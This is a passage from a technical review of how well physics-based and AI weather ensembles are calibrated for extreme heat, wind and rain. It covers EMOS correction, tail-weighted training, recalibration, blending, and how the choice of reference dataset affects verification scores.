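EMOS improved the CRPS of the IFS ensemble by 20% but made its record forecasts worse. The raw ensemble's probabilities for records had summed to about the number that occurred, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.09 for the ratio between the two. After the correction, the ensemble forecast almost three times as many records as occurred. The raw ensemble may have done so well partly because ERA5 also gives averages over grid boxes, so the comparison did not penalize the ensemble for the difference between a grid-box average and a station measurement. Errors in bias and spread may also have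 cancelled out.

EMOS turned WeatherNext 2's large underestimate into an overestimate, but the model's Brier score for records still improved slightly.

The excess grew as the threshold rose. For the IFS ensemble with EMOS, the occurrence ratio was 0.63 at the 99th percentile, 0.36 at the record, 0.19 at half a standard deviation above the record and 0.08 at one standard deviation above it. The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.14, so the forecast probabilities were at least seven times too high. Forecasts from 2020 had the same problem as those from 2022, with a ratio of 0.20 at the record.

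Wang and colleagues could not determine how much of the excess came from the shifted mean, the added variance or the normal shape. Two of their results suggest that the shape does not explain all of the excess. A different version of EMOS for Pangu-Weather, fitted once to three years of forecasts, had a record ratio of 0.54 instead of 0.34. When they made their neural-network correction, STAC, produce a normal distribution, its ratio was 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the usual version. Both figures come from single training runs, so they are weak evidence that a normal distribution can give about the right number of records if its mean and spread are well fitted.

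### Training a model for the tail

If the CRPS is barely sensitive to errors in the tail, an obvious remedy is to train on a score that is more sensitive to them. Wessel and colleagues tried this with the UK Met Office global ensemble's three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. The threshold was 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5th percentile.

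They used three kinds of model. The simplest was EMOS with a normal distribution cut off at zero. Another was a neural network that produces the same kind of distribution but can learn more complicated relationships. The most flexible was a generative network, which assumes no particular distribution and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast.

Wessel and colleagues trained each neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails differed greatly. Some of the networks with a fixed distribution were reasonably calibrated above the threshold, while others were badly miscalibrated. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated there. A forecaster who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore can't tell whether its tail is calibrated.

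They then minimized the CRPS plus γ times an extra term. In one version, this term directly penalized tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance of their combined measure of occurrence and severity from its target. In another version, it was the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 m/s. The table gives the changes on the test data with γ = 5, relative to training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

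| Model | Extra term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% | −1.16% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% | +0.12% |
| Network, fixed distribution | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% | −0.73% |
| Network, fixed distribution | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% | +0.28% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% | −2.03% |
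| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% | +0.43% |

For EMOS, the tail penalty removed about two thirds of the tail miscalibration and nearly tripled the miscalibration over all winds. But ordinary winds had been well calibrated to begin with, so the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms than the loss elsewhere.

The direct penalty had little average effect on the network with a fixed distribution. It helped the versions with the worst tails but slightly harmed some that were already good. It also made the 100 versions more alike, which is useful to someone who will train only one.

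The weighted CRPS seems to offer a better trade-off than the penalty. It cut tail miscalibration by 45–49% in all three models and worsened the CRPS by at most 0.15%. For EMOS, the CRPS may have worsened so little partly because the weighted CRPS is numerically smaller than the penalty, so the same γ = 5 gives it less influence on the fit. But for the network with a fixed distribution, the weighted CRPS was better on every measure in the table.

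Two variations show that penalizing the wrong errors can make forecasts worse. When Wessel and colleagues penalized miscalibration over all winds, the network with a fixed distribution improved by 41% overall but got 59% worse in the tail. When they penalized only errors in severity, not occurrence, the excess PIT values became more even, but every other measure got much worse.

STAC provides a similar comparison for heat. It is trained on the CRPS combined with a version of the CRPS that emphasizes the tail. When Wang and colleagues removed the tail term, the occurrence ratio for records fell from 0.93 to 0.88 at one to seven days ahead, and from 0.92 to 0.75 at eight to ten days. So the tail term reduced the overestimate, mostly at the longer lead times. Its effect on the Brier score was too small to distinguish from chance.

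### Correcting one threshold afterwards

Retraining is impossible for someone who receives forecasts from another organization. The two-curve correction of Shahroudi and Kull needs only the finished forecasts and a separate set of past cases. It replaces a forecast probability p of exceeding the threshold t with r(p), where

log[r/(1 − r)] = c + a log p − b log(1 − p).

They fit a, b and c to all past cases, coded as 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the forecast is unchanged.

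The severity curve s(z) is the share of past exceedances with an excess PIT value of z or less. The new chance of exceeding a higher value y is r(p) × (1 − s(z)), where z is the position of y in the original forecast's tail.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 20 mm and a 2% chance of more than 40 mm. The excess PIT value at 40 mm is then z = 1 − 2%/10% = 0.8. If past cases show that the 10% should be 15%, and that only 70% of exceedances had an excess PIT value of 0.8 or less, the corrected chance of more than 40 mm is 15% × 30%, or 4.5%. The method then scales the probabilities below 20 mm so that they total 85%.

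Shahroudi and Kull's eight test datasets cover subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and building heating demand, but not weather. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training data. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on five random splits, using about 72% of the data for training, 18% for the correction and 10% for the final test.

The main measure is the average distance between the combined ratio and its target, in percentage points. For networks trained on the CRPS, the two-part correction reduced it from 17.4 to 13.6. The average error in the total exceedance probability fell from 1.3 to 0.9 points, and the error in severity from 14.1 to 10.7. A common alternative, which adjusts the whole distribution with a single curve, reduced the main measure only to 16.5. Across all training methods, the two-part correction did better than the single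 curve at the threshold in 80 of 120 comparisons, but was better calibrated over the whole distribution in only 46.

The best result, 12.9, came from networks trained with the threshold-weighted CRPS and then corrected. Their CRPS was also 7% lower than the original networks'. For networks trained with a tail penalty, the correction improved the main measure from 15.0 to 13.4 but worsened the CRPS by about 1.4% and the threshold-weighted CRPS by about 2.5%. Correction can therefore improve the main measure even after training for the tail, though it sometimes worsens other scores.

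The smallest dataset, on the resistance of yacht hulls, had only three to eight exceedances for fitting the correction, and a correction fitted to so few can make forecasts worse. In simulations with about five exceedances and forecasts that were already calibrated, the full correction added 26 percentage points of tail miscalibration. Shahroudi and Kull reduced this to less than one point by giving the correction a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of past exceedances, and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged. The correction therefore gets half its full weight after 50 exceedances, which a single station would take about 14 years of daily forecasts to collect at the 99th percentile.

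Wang and colleagues had far more cases because they pooled all land cells. They corrected only the probability of a heat record, not its severity. For each lead time, they took about 400,000 cases from the WeatherNext 2 forecasts with EMOS for 60 earlier start dates and replaced each probability with the observed frequency, merging groups as CORP does.

This simple step moved the occurrence ratio from 0.51 to 1.03 and improved the Brier score from 23.8 to 21.0. STAC, a much more elaborate neural network, scored 21.2, a difference well within chance. The simple correction appears to be enough for someone who needs only one fixed threshold. Covering several thresholds would require a separate correction for each, and the resulting probabilities might be inconsistent, for example with exceeding 42 °C rated more likely than exceeding 41 °C.

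Such corrections cannot improve resolution, however. At eight to ten days ahead, STAC had a good occurrence ratio of 0.92, while WeatherNext 2 with EMOS had one of 0.37. But when a random case with a record was compared with a random case without one, WeatherNext 2 with EMOS gave the record the higher probability about 96% of the time, against 89% for STAC. Even at day seven, WeatherNext 2 with EMOS would have had the better Brier score, 23.9 against 25.5, if both systems had been perfectly recalibrated. At these ranges, WeatherNext 2 with EMOS was therefore the better starting point despite its worse occurrence ratio, provided enough past records were available to correct it.

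## AI ensembles tested against the numerical ensemble

AI ensembles take their spread from patterns in past weather, so they can avoid the IFS ensemble's narrow range near the ground. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested two AI ensembles against the IFS ensemble on temperature forecasts for all land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead.

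### Heat up to the local record

The two AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, which has 64 members and was trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast with 56 members. WeatherGen uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible weather map is left. The comparison also included a version of the IFS corrected with EMOS, which was fitted for each grid cell to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. All the Brier scores and CRPS values are fair scores, so differences in ensemble size should not affect the comparison.

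The thresholds are specific to each grid cell, month and time of day, so an unusually warm January night can count as extreme heat. They range from the 90th percentile of ERA5 temperatures in 1979–2017 to the highest value in those years, the local record. The reference data for 2022 are HRES-fc0. The table shows results for forecasts made three days ahead, with Brier skill given as the percentage improvement over the raw IFS ensemble.

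| Forecast | Occurrence ratio, 90th percentile | Occurrence ratio, record | Brier skill, 90th percentile | Brier skill, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 1.14 | 1.48 | 0 | 0 |
| IFS with EMOS | 0.89 | 0.72 | 11% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 | 16% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | about 1 | 0.97 | 23% | 24% |

For every 100 heat records implied by the raw IFS probabilities, 148 occurred. EMOS overcorrected, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so that 72 records occurred for every 100 forecast. Both AI ensembles forecast close to the right number of events at every threshold without any correction.

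The rising ratio of the raw IFS is consistent with its having too little spread. Its spread was 65–70% of its typical error in the first days of the forecast and still only 88% after five days. When the outcome fell outside the ensemble's range, it was far more often above the warmest member than below the coldest.

The AI ensembles were also well calibrated for severity. Their excess PIT values were less than 2 percentage points from an even spread.

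The 90% intervals for Brier skill at the record are narrow, at 23–26% for WeatherNext 2, 20–22% for WeatherGen and 13–15% for EMOS. WeatherGen and EMOS improved on the raw IFS by similar amounts in ordinary CRPS, 17% and 14%, but the gap between them was wider for records. The CRPS alone therefore understates WeatherGen's advantage over EMOS for extreme heat.

The AI ensembles were significantly better than the corrected IFS in 279 of 280 comparisons across all thresholds, lead times and both scores for extremes. These comparisons all use the same year of weather, so they are much weaker evidence than 280 independent tests would be. The advantage over the raw IFS shrinks at longer lead times, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days for the 99th percentile.

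Better calibration probably explains only part of this advantage. The AI ensembles' lead was larger by day than by night, even though the raw IFS was much better calibrated by day. The AI ensembles therefore also seem to have been better at identifying which days would be hot.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of observed records were above every member of the raw IFS ensemble, which had therefore given them a probability of 0%. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Some misses are unavoidable, since even a perfect ensemble of this size often has no member above a threshold that has a true 1% or 2% chance of being exceeded.

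Exaggerated probabilities also reduce the share of missed records, so a low share doesn't prove that a forecast is good. The EMOS version missed only 9–16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast far too many records and had a worse Brier score.

The advantage varied by region. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 31–32% in Asia and by up to 30% in the Americas at the highest thresholds. For records in Australia and the southern extratropics, it improved the score by 9–12%, and WeatherGen by only 1–2%. EMOS improved the score by only 2–3% in Africa but matched the AI ensembles for records in South America. A few heatwaves can dominate a region's results in a single year, so these differences may not hold in other years.

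Wessel, Spuler and colleagues also tested 2020 forecasts from two AI systems, this time with ERA5 as the reference. A version of GenCast trained on ERA5 forecast slightly too many extremes but was better calibrated than the IFS. NeuralGCM, which combines equations for the movement of air with learned components, was tested on temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level. It forecast about the right number of extremes and beat the IFS at most thresholds, but its advantage for record temperatures could have been due to chance.

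ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, so the 2022 results may not apply to the current one.

### An earlier result in favour of the IFS

Two years earlier, the comparison had gone slightly the other way. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, tested a 58-member version of the ensemble they later enlarged to 7,424 members. They had trained its AI model, SFNO, to minimize the squared error of a single forecast, then created the spread by using separately trained copies of the model and making small changes to the starting state.

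For temperatures above the local 95th percentile in summer 2023, the IFS ensemble was slightly better calibrated than SFNO two and four days ahead. When SFNO gave a 20–30% chance of extreme heat, such heat occurred more often than that. Five and ten days ahead, the two ensembles were about equally well calibrated.

SFNO and the IFS also had similar scores. SFNO was behind overall, with a CRPS for ordinary temperatures about as good as that of an IFS forecast made 12 to 18 hours earlier. It was slightly ahead on the threshold-weighted CRPS for extreme heat.

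SFNO did worse when it gave extreme cold or wind a probability above about 70% ten days ahead, because these events happened less often than forecast. Such forecasts made up less than 1% of the total for temperature and less than 0.1% for wind, so they hardly affected the average scores.

Mahesh and colleagues checked SFNO against ERA5 but the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis, so a small difference in calibration could come partly from the reference data. Newer AI ensembles are trained to produce a good spread from the start, so the SFNO result is weak evidence about their calibration.

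### Beyond the record

A local record is still a fairly common threshold when there are hundreds of thousands of grid cells. *Beyond the record*, also from October 2026, raises the threshold further in units of local variability. For each place and month, one unit is the standard deviation of the month's highest temperature from year to year. If a city's July record is 40 °C and its highest July temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C, the threshold two units beyond the record is 43 °C. (Wang and colleagues used a different unit, based on daily temperatures.)

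Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the IFS with the AI ensembles WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini. GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, had 32 members, and the other three AI ensembles had 64. The forecasts covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, on a 1.5-degree grid, at lead times of two, five, seven and ten days. ERA5 supplied the records for 1979–2021 and the reference data for 2022.

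The table shows results for two-day-ahead forecasts of heat two units beyond the record. Its ratios are observed frequency divided by forecast probability, the inverse of those the study reports. The expected counts are approximate because the study weights grid cells by area.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio | Exceedances expected from the forecasts | Exceedances observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 0.12 | about 233 | 28 |
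| GenCast-mini | 0.40 | about 71 | 28 |
| U-Cast | 0.45 | about 62 | 28 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.47 | about 19 | 28 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 1.56 | about 18 | 28 |

The IFS forecast probabilities were about eight times the observed frequency. Those from GenCast-mini and U-Cast were more than twice the observed frequency, while those from WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen were about two thirds of it.

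Only the IFS result is clear, because the 28 exceedances are grid-cell cases that may belong to just a few heatwaves. In the extreme case, all 28 came from one heatwave and the forecast exceedances would come in groups of the same size. The IFS would then have forecast 8.3 heatwaves when one occurred. If heatwaves are independent, the chance of getting one or none is about 0.2%. U-Cast would have forecast 2.2 heatwaves and GenCast-mini 2.5. Both forecasts are easily compatible with one heatwave, as are those of the AI ensembles that gave too little probability.

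All four AI ensembles nevertheless scored better than the IFS. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS for heat was 18–34% better at the record and 55–62% better two units beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvements were 2–10% and 26–46%.

The four systems were not all trained on the same years. GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018 and WeatherNext 2's in 2021, so a new record in 2022 could fall further outside one system's training data than another's. The comparison therefore shows which available system did better, but not which method extrapolates better.

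### How a poorly calibrated forecast can win

An ensemble can score better than another on extreme heat without giving higher probabilities when it occurs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases are extreme events, all among the 1,600 most dangerous cases. Forecaster A gives each of those 1,600 cases a probability of 5%, and forecaster B gives each 0.4%. Both give all other cases 0%. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's squared errors.

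| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio | 0.125 | 1.56 |
| Error in the 10 cases with an event | 9.03 | 9.92 |
| Error in the cases without an event | 3.98 | 0.03 |
| Total error | 13.00 | 9.95 |

B's Brier score is 23% better than A's, although B's probabilities were too low and it did worse than A on every event that happened. The whole gain comes from the 1,590 dangerous cases in which nothing happened. This is a real improvement, because false alarms do harm. But always forecasting 0% would give a total error of 10, almost as good as B's and much better than A's. Beating a baseline that exaggerates extreme risks is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is useful.

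Van Velthoven and colleagues split the threshold-weighted CRPS in the same way. In two-day forecasts with the threshold at the heat record, WeatherNext 2 improved the score by 21%, and about 99% of this gain came from cases in which no record occurred. For the other three AI ensembles, such cases accounted for 54–58% of the gain.

At two units beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini did worse than the IFS on the 28 exceedances, but their better scores on the other cases more than offset this. U-Cast did slightly better than the IFS on the exceedances, but 98% of its gain came from the other cases. So the AI ensembles' growing advantage for extreme heat came mainly from the IFS giving too high a probability to exceedances that rarely happened.

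For extreme cold, by contrast, all four AI ensembles did better than the IFS two days ahead on the 203 actual exceedances of the threshold two units beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average error on them was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the IFS, and its overall score was 41.5% better. For GenCast-mini, about 86% of the gain came from the actual exceedances. ArchesWeatherGen's advantage fell from 41% at the record to 20% at two units beyond it, so the AI advantage did not grow steadily with the threshold.

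### Opposite errors in the IFS

The two October 2026 studies find opposite errors in the same numerical ensemble, the IFS. In Wessel, Spuler and colleagues' study, it gave too little probability to extreme heat, and the shortfall grew as the threshold approached the record. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, it gave about eight times too much probability to heat well beyond the record. The thresholds differ, but a shortfall that grows toward the record should not become such a large excess beyond it. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different reference data, HRES-fc0 in one and ERA5 in the other.

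Both studies conclude that AI ensembles beat the IFS on record heat, but they give different reasons, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, the AI ensembles scored better partly because they gave more probability to records that happened, while with ERA5 it was largely because they gave less probability to records that didn't.

### Wind

AI ensembles have performed less well on extreme wind. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, three of the four AI ensembles improved on the IFS's threshold-weighted CRPS by 16–19% in two-day forecasts of record wind. The fourth, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse than the IFS, and 36.5% worse at two units beyond the record.

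At longer lead times, the advantage mostly disappeared at the highest thresholds. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen clearly beat the IFS on both scores. U-Cast had a slightly better Brier score than the IFS but a slightly worse threshold-weighted CRPS. WeatherNext 2 was worse than the IFS on both, by 21% on the Brier score. Its occurrence ratio was 0.19, so it gave about five times too much probability to extreme wind, and GenCast-mini's ratio was 0.15. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had given too little probability to extreme heat. A model's calibration for one variable and lead time is therefore not a reliable indicator of its calibration for another.

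Good performance on ordinary winds also doesn't guarantee good performance on strong ones. In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were almost 20% worse than the IFS on the CRPS for all winds, but better than the IFS for record winds.

Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, found a small difference in the other direction. They compared their AI ensemble, Bris CRPS-FFT, with MEPS, the physics-based ensemble that Nordic weather services use, at 254 Norwegian stations over a year. Bris CRPS-FFT has a resolution of 2.5 km over the Nordic countries and 31 km elsewhere. Both ensembles had 30 members and made forecasts up to 60 hours ahead.

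The AI ensemble's CRPS was 13% better than MEPS's for temperature but only 0.8% better for wind. At individual wind thresholds, its Brier skill was about the same as MEPS's or slightly worse. Nordhagen and colleagues suggest that weak winds, which are much more common, dominate the CRPS. For rain, the two ensembles were about equally good on the CRPS and at individual thresholds.

The AI ensemble also had less spread than MEPS for temperature, wind, rain and air pressure. One probable reason is that all its members started from the same state of the atmosphere, while the MEPS members started from slightly different ones. Another is that the model had partly memorized its training data, which covered only about five years at high resolution.

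Two days ahead of Storm Dave, both ensembles gave high probabilities of strong-gale winds along the exposed southern Norwegian coast, but low probabilities at some coastal and mountain stations where such winds occurred. The AI ensemble's area of high probability was larger and more continuous, which may be another sign of too little spread.

### Heavy rain

Rain is harder to forecast than temperature, and measurements of it differ. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, was trained on rainfall from ERA5, which has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain compared with satellite estimates. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained it on IMERG, a satellite dataset. They kept the same network design and training score, and named the new version Laxmi.

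They then compared how often each model produced a given amount of rain between 60°S and 60°N with how often IMERG recorded it. Laxmi produced more than 50 mm in a day 68% as often as IMERG, while AIFS-CRPS and the IFS did so only about 30% as often. Laxmi produced more than 100 mm about 38% as often as IMERG, and the IFS about 17% as often.

The models' ranking changed at the highest amounts. Laxmi produced almost no days with more than 300 mm, while the IFS produced them about a tenth as often as they occurred. All the models therefore underestimated the probability of heavy rain, and did so more severely at higher thresholds.

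These occurrence ratios are only rough, because the forecasts came from 94 start times in 2024, while the IMERG frequencies covered January 2023 to September 2025. The ratios also don't measure whether the models forecast heavy rain on the right days and in the right places.

The scores do take this into account. One day ahead, Laxmi's CRPS was 19% better than that of AIFS-CRPS and 20% better than that of the IFS. Its Brier skill score at the 95th percentile was 57% and 54% higher, respectively. These last two figures are relative changes in a skill score, so they look larger than the change in the Brier score. If the skill score rose by 57% from 0.20 to 0.31, for example, the Brier score would improve by only 14%.

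Laxmi also had a more realistic spread. One day ahead, its spread was 83% of its typical error, compared with 66% for the IFS and 50% for AIFS-CRPS. By day 15, Laxmi's ratio had risen above 97%, while the IFS never exceeded 83% and AIFS-CRPS never exceeded 77%.

The main weakness of this comparison is that Schmitt and colleagues both trained and tested Laxmi on IMERG, so some of its advantage may come from learning IMERG's errors. Because Laxmi and AIFS-CRPS are otherwise so similar, the experiment is good evidence that the training data caused much of AIFS-CRPS's shortfall relative to IMERG. It is weaker evidence that Laxmi's forecasts are closer to the rain that actually fell.

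Ten tropical storms that reached India showed a similar pattern. At a threshold of 150 mm, Laxmi had the best Brier score for seven storms, the IFS for two and AIFS-CRPS for one. At 250 mm, Laxmi and the IFS each had the best score for five storms. Ten storms are too few to rank the two models at 250 mm, but these results give no evidence that Laxmi's advantage extends to the heaviest rain.

### Winter temperatures months ahead

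An AI ensemble can also be overconfident about common events when it lacks information about the ocean. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (Antonio, Strommen and Christensen, 2025) tests GenCast in four-month forecasts started on 1 November of each year from 2004 to 2024, and compares it with SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system, using 20 members of each. The event was an average December–February temperature above the lowest third of local values, which happens in about two winters out of three.

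GenCast can't forecast the ocean, so Antonio and colleagues had to supply sea surface temperatures. In one version, they assumed that any departure from normal on 1 November would last all winter. These forecasts were overconfident, especially at low probabilities, and clearly less well calibrated than SEAS5. In another, they supplied the temperatures later observed. Those forecasts lay very close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, closer than those of SEAS5.

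This suggests that the overconfidence came mainly from giving all 20 members the same sea temperatures, which left out any uncertainty about how the sea would change. The better version could not have been a real forecast, however, because it used information from the future. Neither GenCast nor SEAS5 received the usual correction for long-term drift, which might have changed the comparison. The results cover only 21 winters, so the reliability diagrams contain little independent evidence.

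### Blending AI and numerical ensembles

Forecasters don't have to choose between the two kinds of ensemble. They can average their exceedance probabilities, for example by giving one a weight of 80% and the other 20%. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the Brier score of the blend is

w × BS₁ + (1 − w) × BS₂ − w(1 − w) × average of (p₁ − p₂)²,

where BS₁ and BS₂ are the two ensembles' Brier scores and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. The last term is never negative, so the blend always scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. It gains most when the two ensembles often disagree.

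Suppose one ensemble gives a 10% chance of frost and the other gives 40%. A blend with 80% weight on the first gives 16%. If there is no frost, the ensembles' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, and their weighted average is 0.04. The blend's squared error is 0.0256, which is below that average but worse than the better ensemble's. The blend can beat both ensembles over a season only if they are nearly equally good or have different errors.

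Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested temperature forecasts at British stations from November 2024 to January 2025. They blended the Met Office's physics-based ensemble with AIFS-CRPS, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The thresholds were roughly the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of all the observations.

The Met Office ensemble had the better Brier score for the first four days at all three thresholds. On day five, AIFS-CRPS scored better at the middle and upper thresholds. The blend beat both at every threshold and lead time. It had better resolution than either ensemble, and its reliability was similar to that of the better one.

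Blending the Met Office ensemble with the IFS worked about as well overall as blending it with AIFS-CRPS, so the benefit did not depend on one of the models being an AI model. Two days ahead, disagreement between the models reduced the CRPS by about 12% in the blend with AIFS-CRPS and 11% in the blend with the IFS. The reduction was 9% when the IFS and AIFS-CRPS were combined. These two have more similar errors, probably because AIFS-CRPS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an older version of the IFS. A blend of all three models did best.

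Part of the gain may come from having more members. The Met Office ensemble had 18 and the other two had 50 each. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues did not use fair scores, which correct for ensemble size. With perfect calibration, an 18-member ensemble would score about 3.5% worse than a 50-member one from the same model, so adding members from any good model should help.

Blending can also make calibrated forecasts underconfident. Suppose two calibrated forecasters have independent evidence about an event with a base rate of 50%, and both give it an 80% chance. Together, their evidence implies a 94% chance, but the average is still 80%. Blending can therefore bring overconfident ensembles closer to calibration. In the British test, correcting the separate ensembles with EMOS improved the blend, and applying EMOS again to the blend improved it further, especially at short lead times.

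The highest threshold in this test was only the 90th percentile, and blending could make the probabilities worse at rarer thresholds. A blend's total forecast probability is the weighted average of its parts, so one ensemble that forecasts far too much probability can dominate the blend. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, two units beyond the heat record, WeatherNext 2 gave 0.68 times the right probability and the IFS gave 8.31 times. A blend with 80% of the weight on WeatherNext 2 and 20% on the IFS would have given 2.2 times the right probability, an occurrence ratio of 0.45.

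## How the choice of observations changes the result

An observed frequency depends on the data used to count the exceedances. Thermometer readings contain errors, and most of the globe has no weather station nearby. Global tests therefore rely on datasets such as ERA5 and HRES-fc0, in which a weather model fills the gaps between measurements. Errors in these data matter little for common events but can change the result for rare ones.

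### A perfect forecast and an imperfect thermometer

Suppose the true temperature follows a standard normal distribution, and the thermometer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.044. A perfect forecast of the true temperature gives the right overall probability that it will pass a high threshold, but the readings pass that threshold more often.

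| True chance of exceeding the threshold | Occurrence ratio with random error | Share of recorded exceedances that really happened | Occurrence ratio if every reading is 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 76% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 1.29 | 61% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 1.54 | 49% | 0.35 |
| 0.01% | 1.84 | 40% | 0.29 |

The ratio rises because far more true values lie just below a high threshold than just above it. For every 1,000 true exceedances of the 0.1% threshold, the random error removes about 240 and adds about 780 false ones.

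The last column shows a constant error of the same size, which distorts the ratio more than the random error does. A constant error can raise or lower the ratio. Readings 0.3 too high would give ratios of 1.63 at the 10% threshold and 3.14 at the 0.01% threshold.

Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, show the same effect on a whole distribution. A perfect forecast appears to have too little spread when it is checked against noisy observations. An occurrence ratio that rises with the threshold can therefore come from an ensemble with too little spread, noisy observations or both, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

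### Two versions of the same year

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted heat records over land in 2022 in both datasets, using the same thresholds from ERA5's history. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both, which is 51% of ERA5's records and 40% of HRES-fc0's. Many of the others fell on nearby days or in neighbouring grid cells, so both datasets often showed a heatwave but differed in exactly where and when it broke a record.

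HRES-fc0 and ERA5 agreed better on common events. At the 90th percentile, the two shares were 65% and 75%. These figures imply that HRES-fc0 had about 13% fewer exceedances than ERA5 at that threshold but 28% more at the record.

Part of the difference comes from resolution. HRES-fc0 has a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 one of about 31 km, so ERA5 may average a warm valley with the cold ridges around it. If HRES-fc0 makes the valley 2 °C warmer every day, it can exceed ERA5's record on a day that is only moderately hot for the valley. HRES-fc0 had many more exceedances in mountains and along coasts. It was also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and over South and East Asia, so it sets fewer records there.

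Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two because it comes from a newer version of the IFS, uses more observations and has a finer grid. This seems reasonable for the temperatures themselves. But the thresholds come from ERA5, so a "record" in HRES-fc0 is a value that breaks the ERA5 record. It may not be the highest value HRES-fc0 would have shown over the same decades.

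### Models do best on the data they learned from

The AI ensembles clearly beat the IFS in 2022 when the forecasts were checked against HRES-fc0. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen scored much closer to the IFS. Both still had better Brier scores for records at a lead time of 3.5 days, when it is daytime over most land, but the IFS was better at three days, when it is night over most land.

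Most of the AI ensembles' deficit came from records that were only in HRES-fc0. Both ensembles gave these cases much higher probabilities than the IFS did, which counted as successes against HRES-fc0 and as false alarms against the other dataset. They had been trained or fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, so they had learned to predict its warm valley temperatures.

By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS on extremes in 2020 when ERA5 was the reference, but it was the worst of the tested models when HRES-fc0 was the reference. Even a simple correction can improve a forecast's score if it is fitted to the reference dataset. With ERA5 as the reference, EMOS fitted to ERA5 gave the IFS a better CRPS than either operational AI ensemble, while EMOS fitted to HRES-fc0 left the IFS no better than its raw ensemble.

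Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar split. When scored against ERA5, all four AI ensembles they tested had a better CRPS than the IFS for temperature forecasts two days ahead. Against HRES-fc0, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 had a CRPS 43–61% worse than the IFS, while WeatherNext 2, which had been fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, had one 31% better. The training data probably explain much of this difference, although the four systems also differ in design.

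With HRES-fc0 as the reference, the three ERA5-trained ensembles generally performed worse than the IFS for heat records but mostly performed better at thresholds further beyond the record. Their advantage for the most extreme heat therefore depends less on the reference than their advantage at the record does.

The IFS can benefit from its reference too. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that ERA5 may favour AI models because they were trained on it, while ECMWF's operational analysis may favour the IFS. Scoring each model against the dataset it was trained on or started from removes a penalty for harmless differences between datasets, but the models are then forecasting partly different events. Using one reference for all models avoids this problem but favours whichever model was trained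 on it.

### What the stations showed

Forecasts can be checked against weather station readings, which don't depend on a model's grid. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, took each forecast from the nearest land grid cell within 30 km, and set the thresholds from each station's own readings in 1979–2017. This avoids the mismatch that arises when the threshold comes from one dataset and the outcome from another.

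The AI ensembles again beat the IFS. For records, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at 3.5 days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The three-day gains are less than half the 24% and 21% found with HRES-fc0. This suggests that the original result was right about which forecasts were better, but that the size of the gain depended heavily on the reference.

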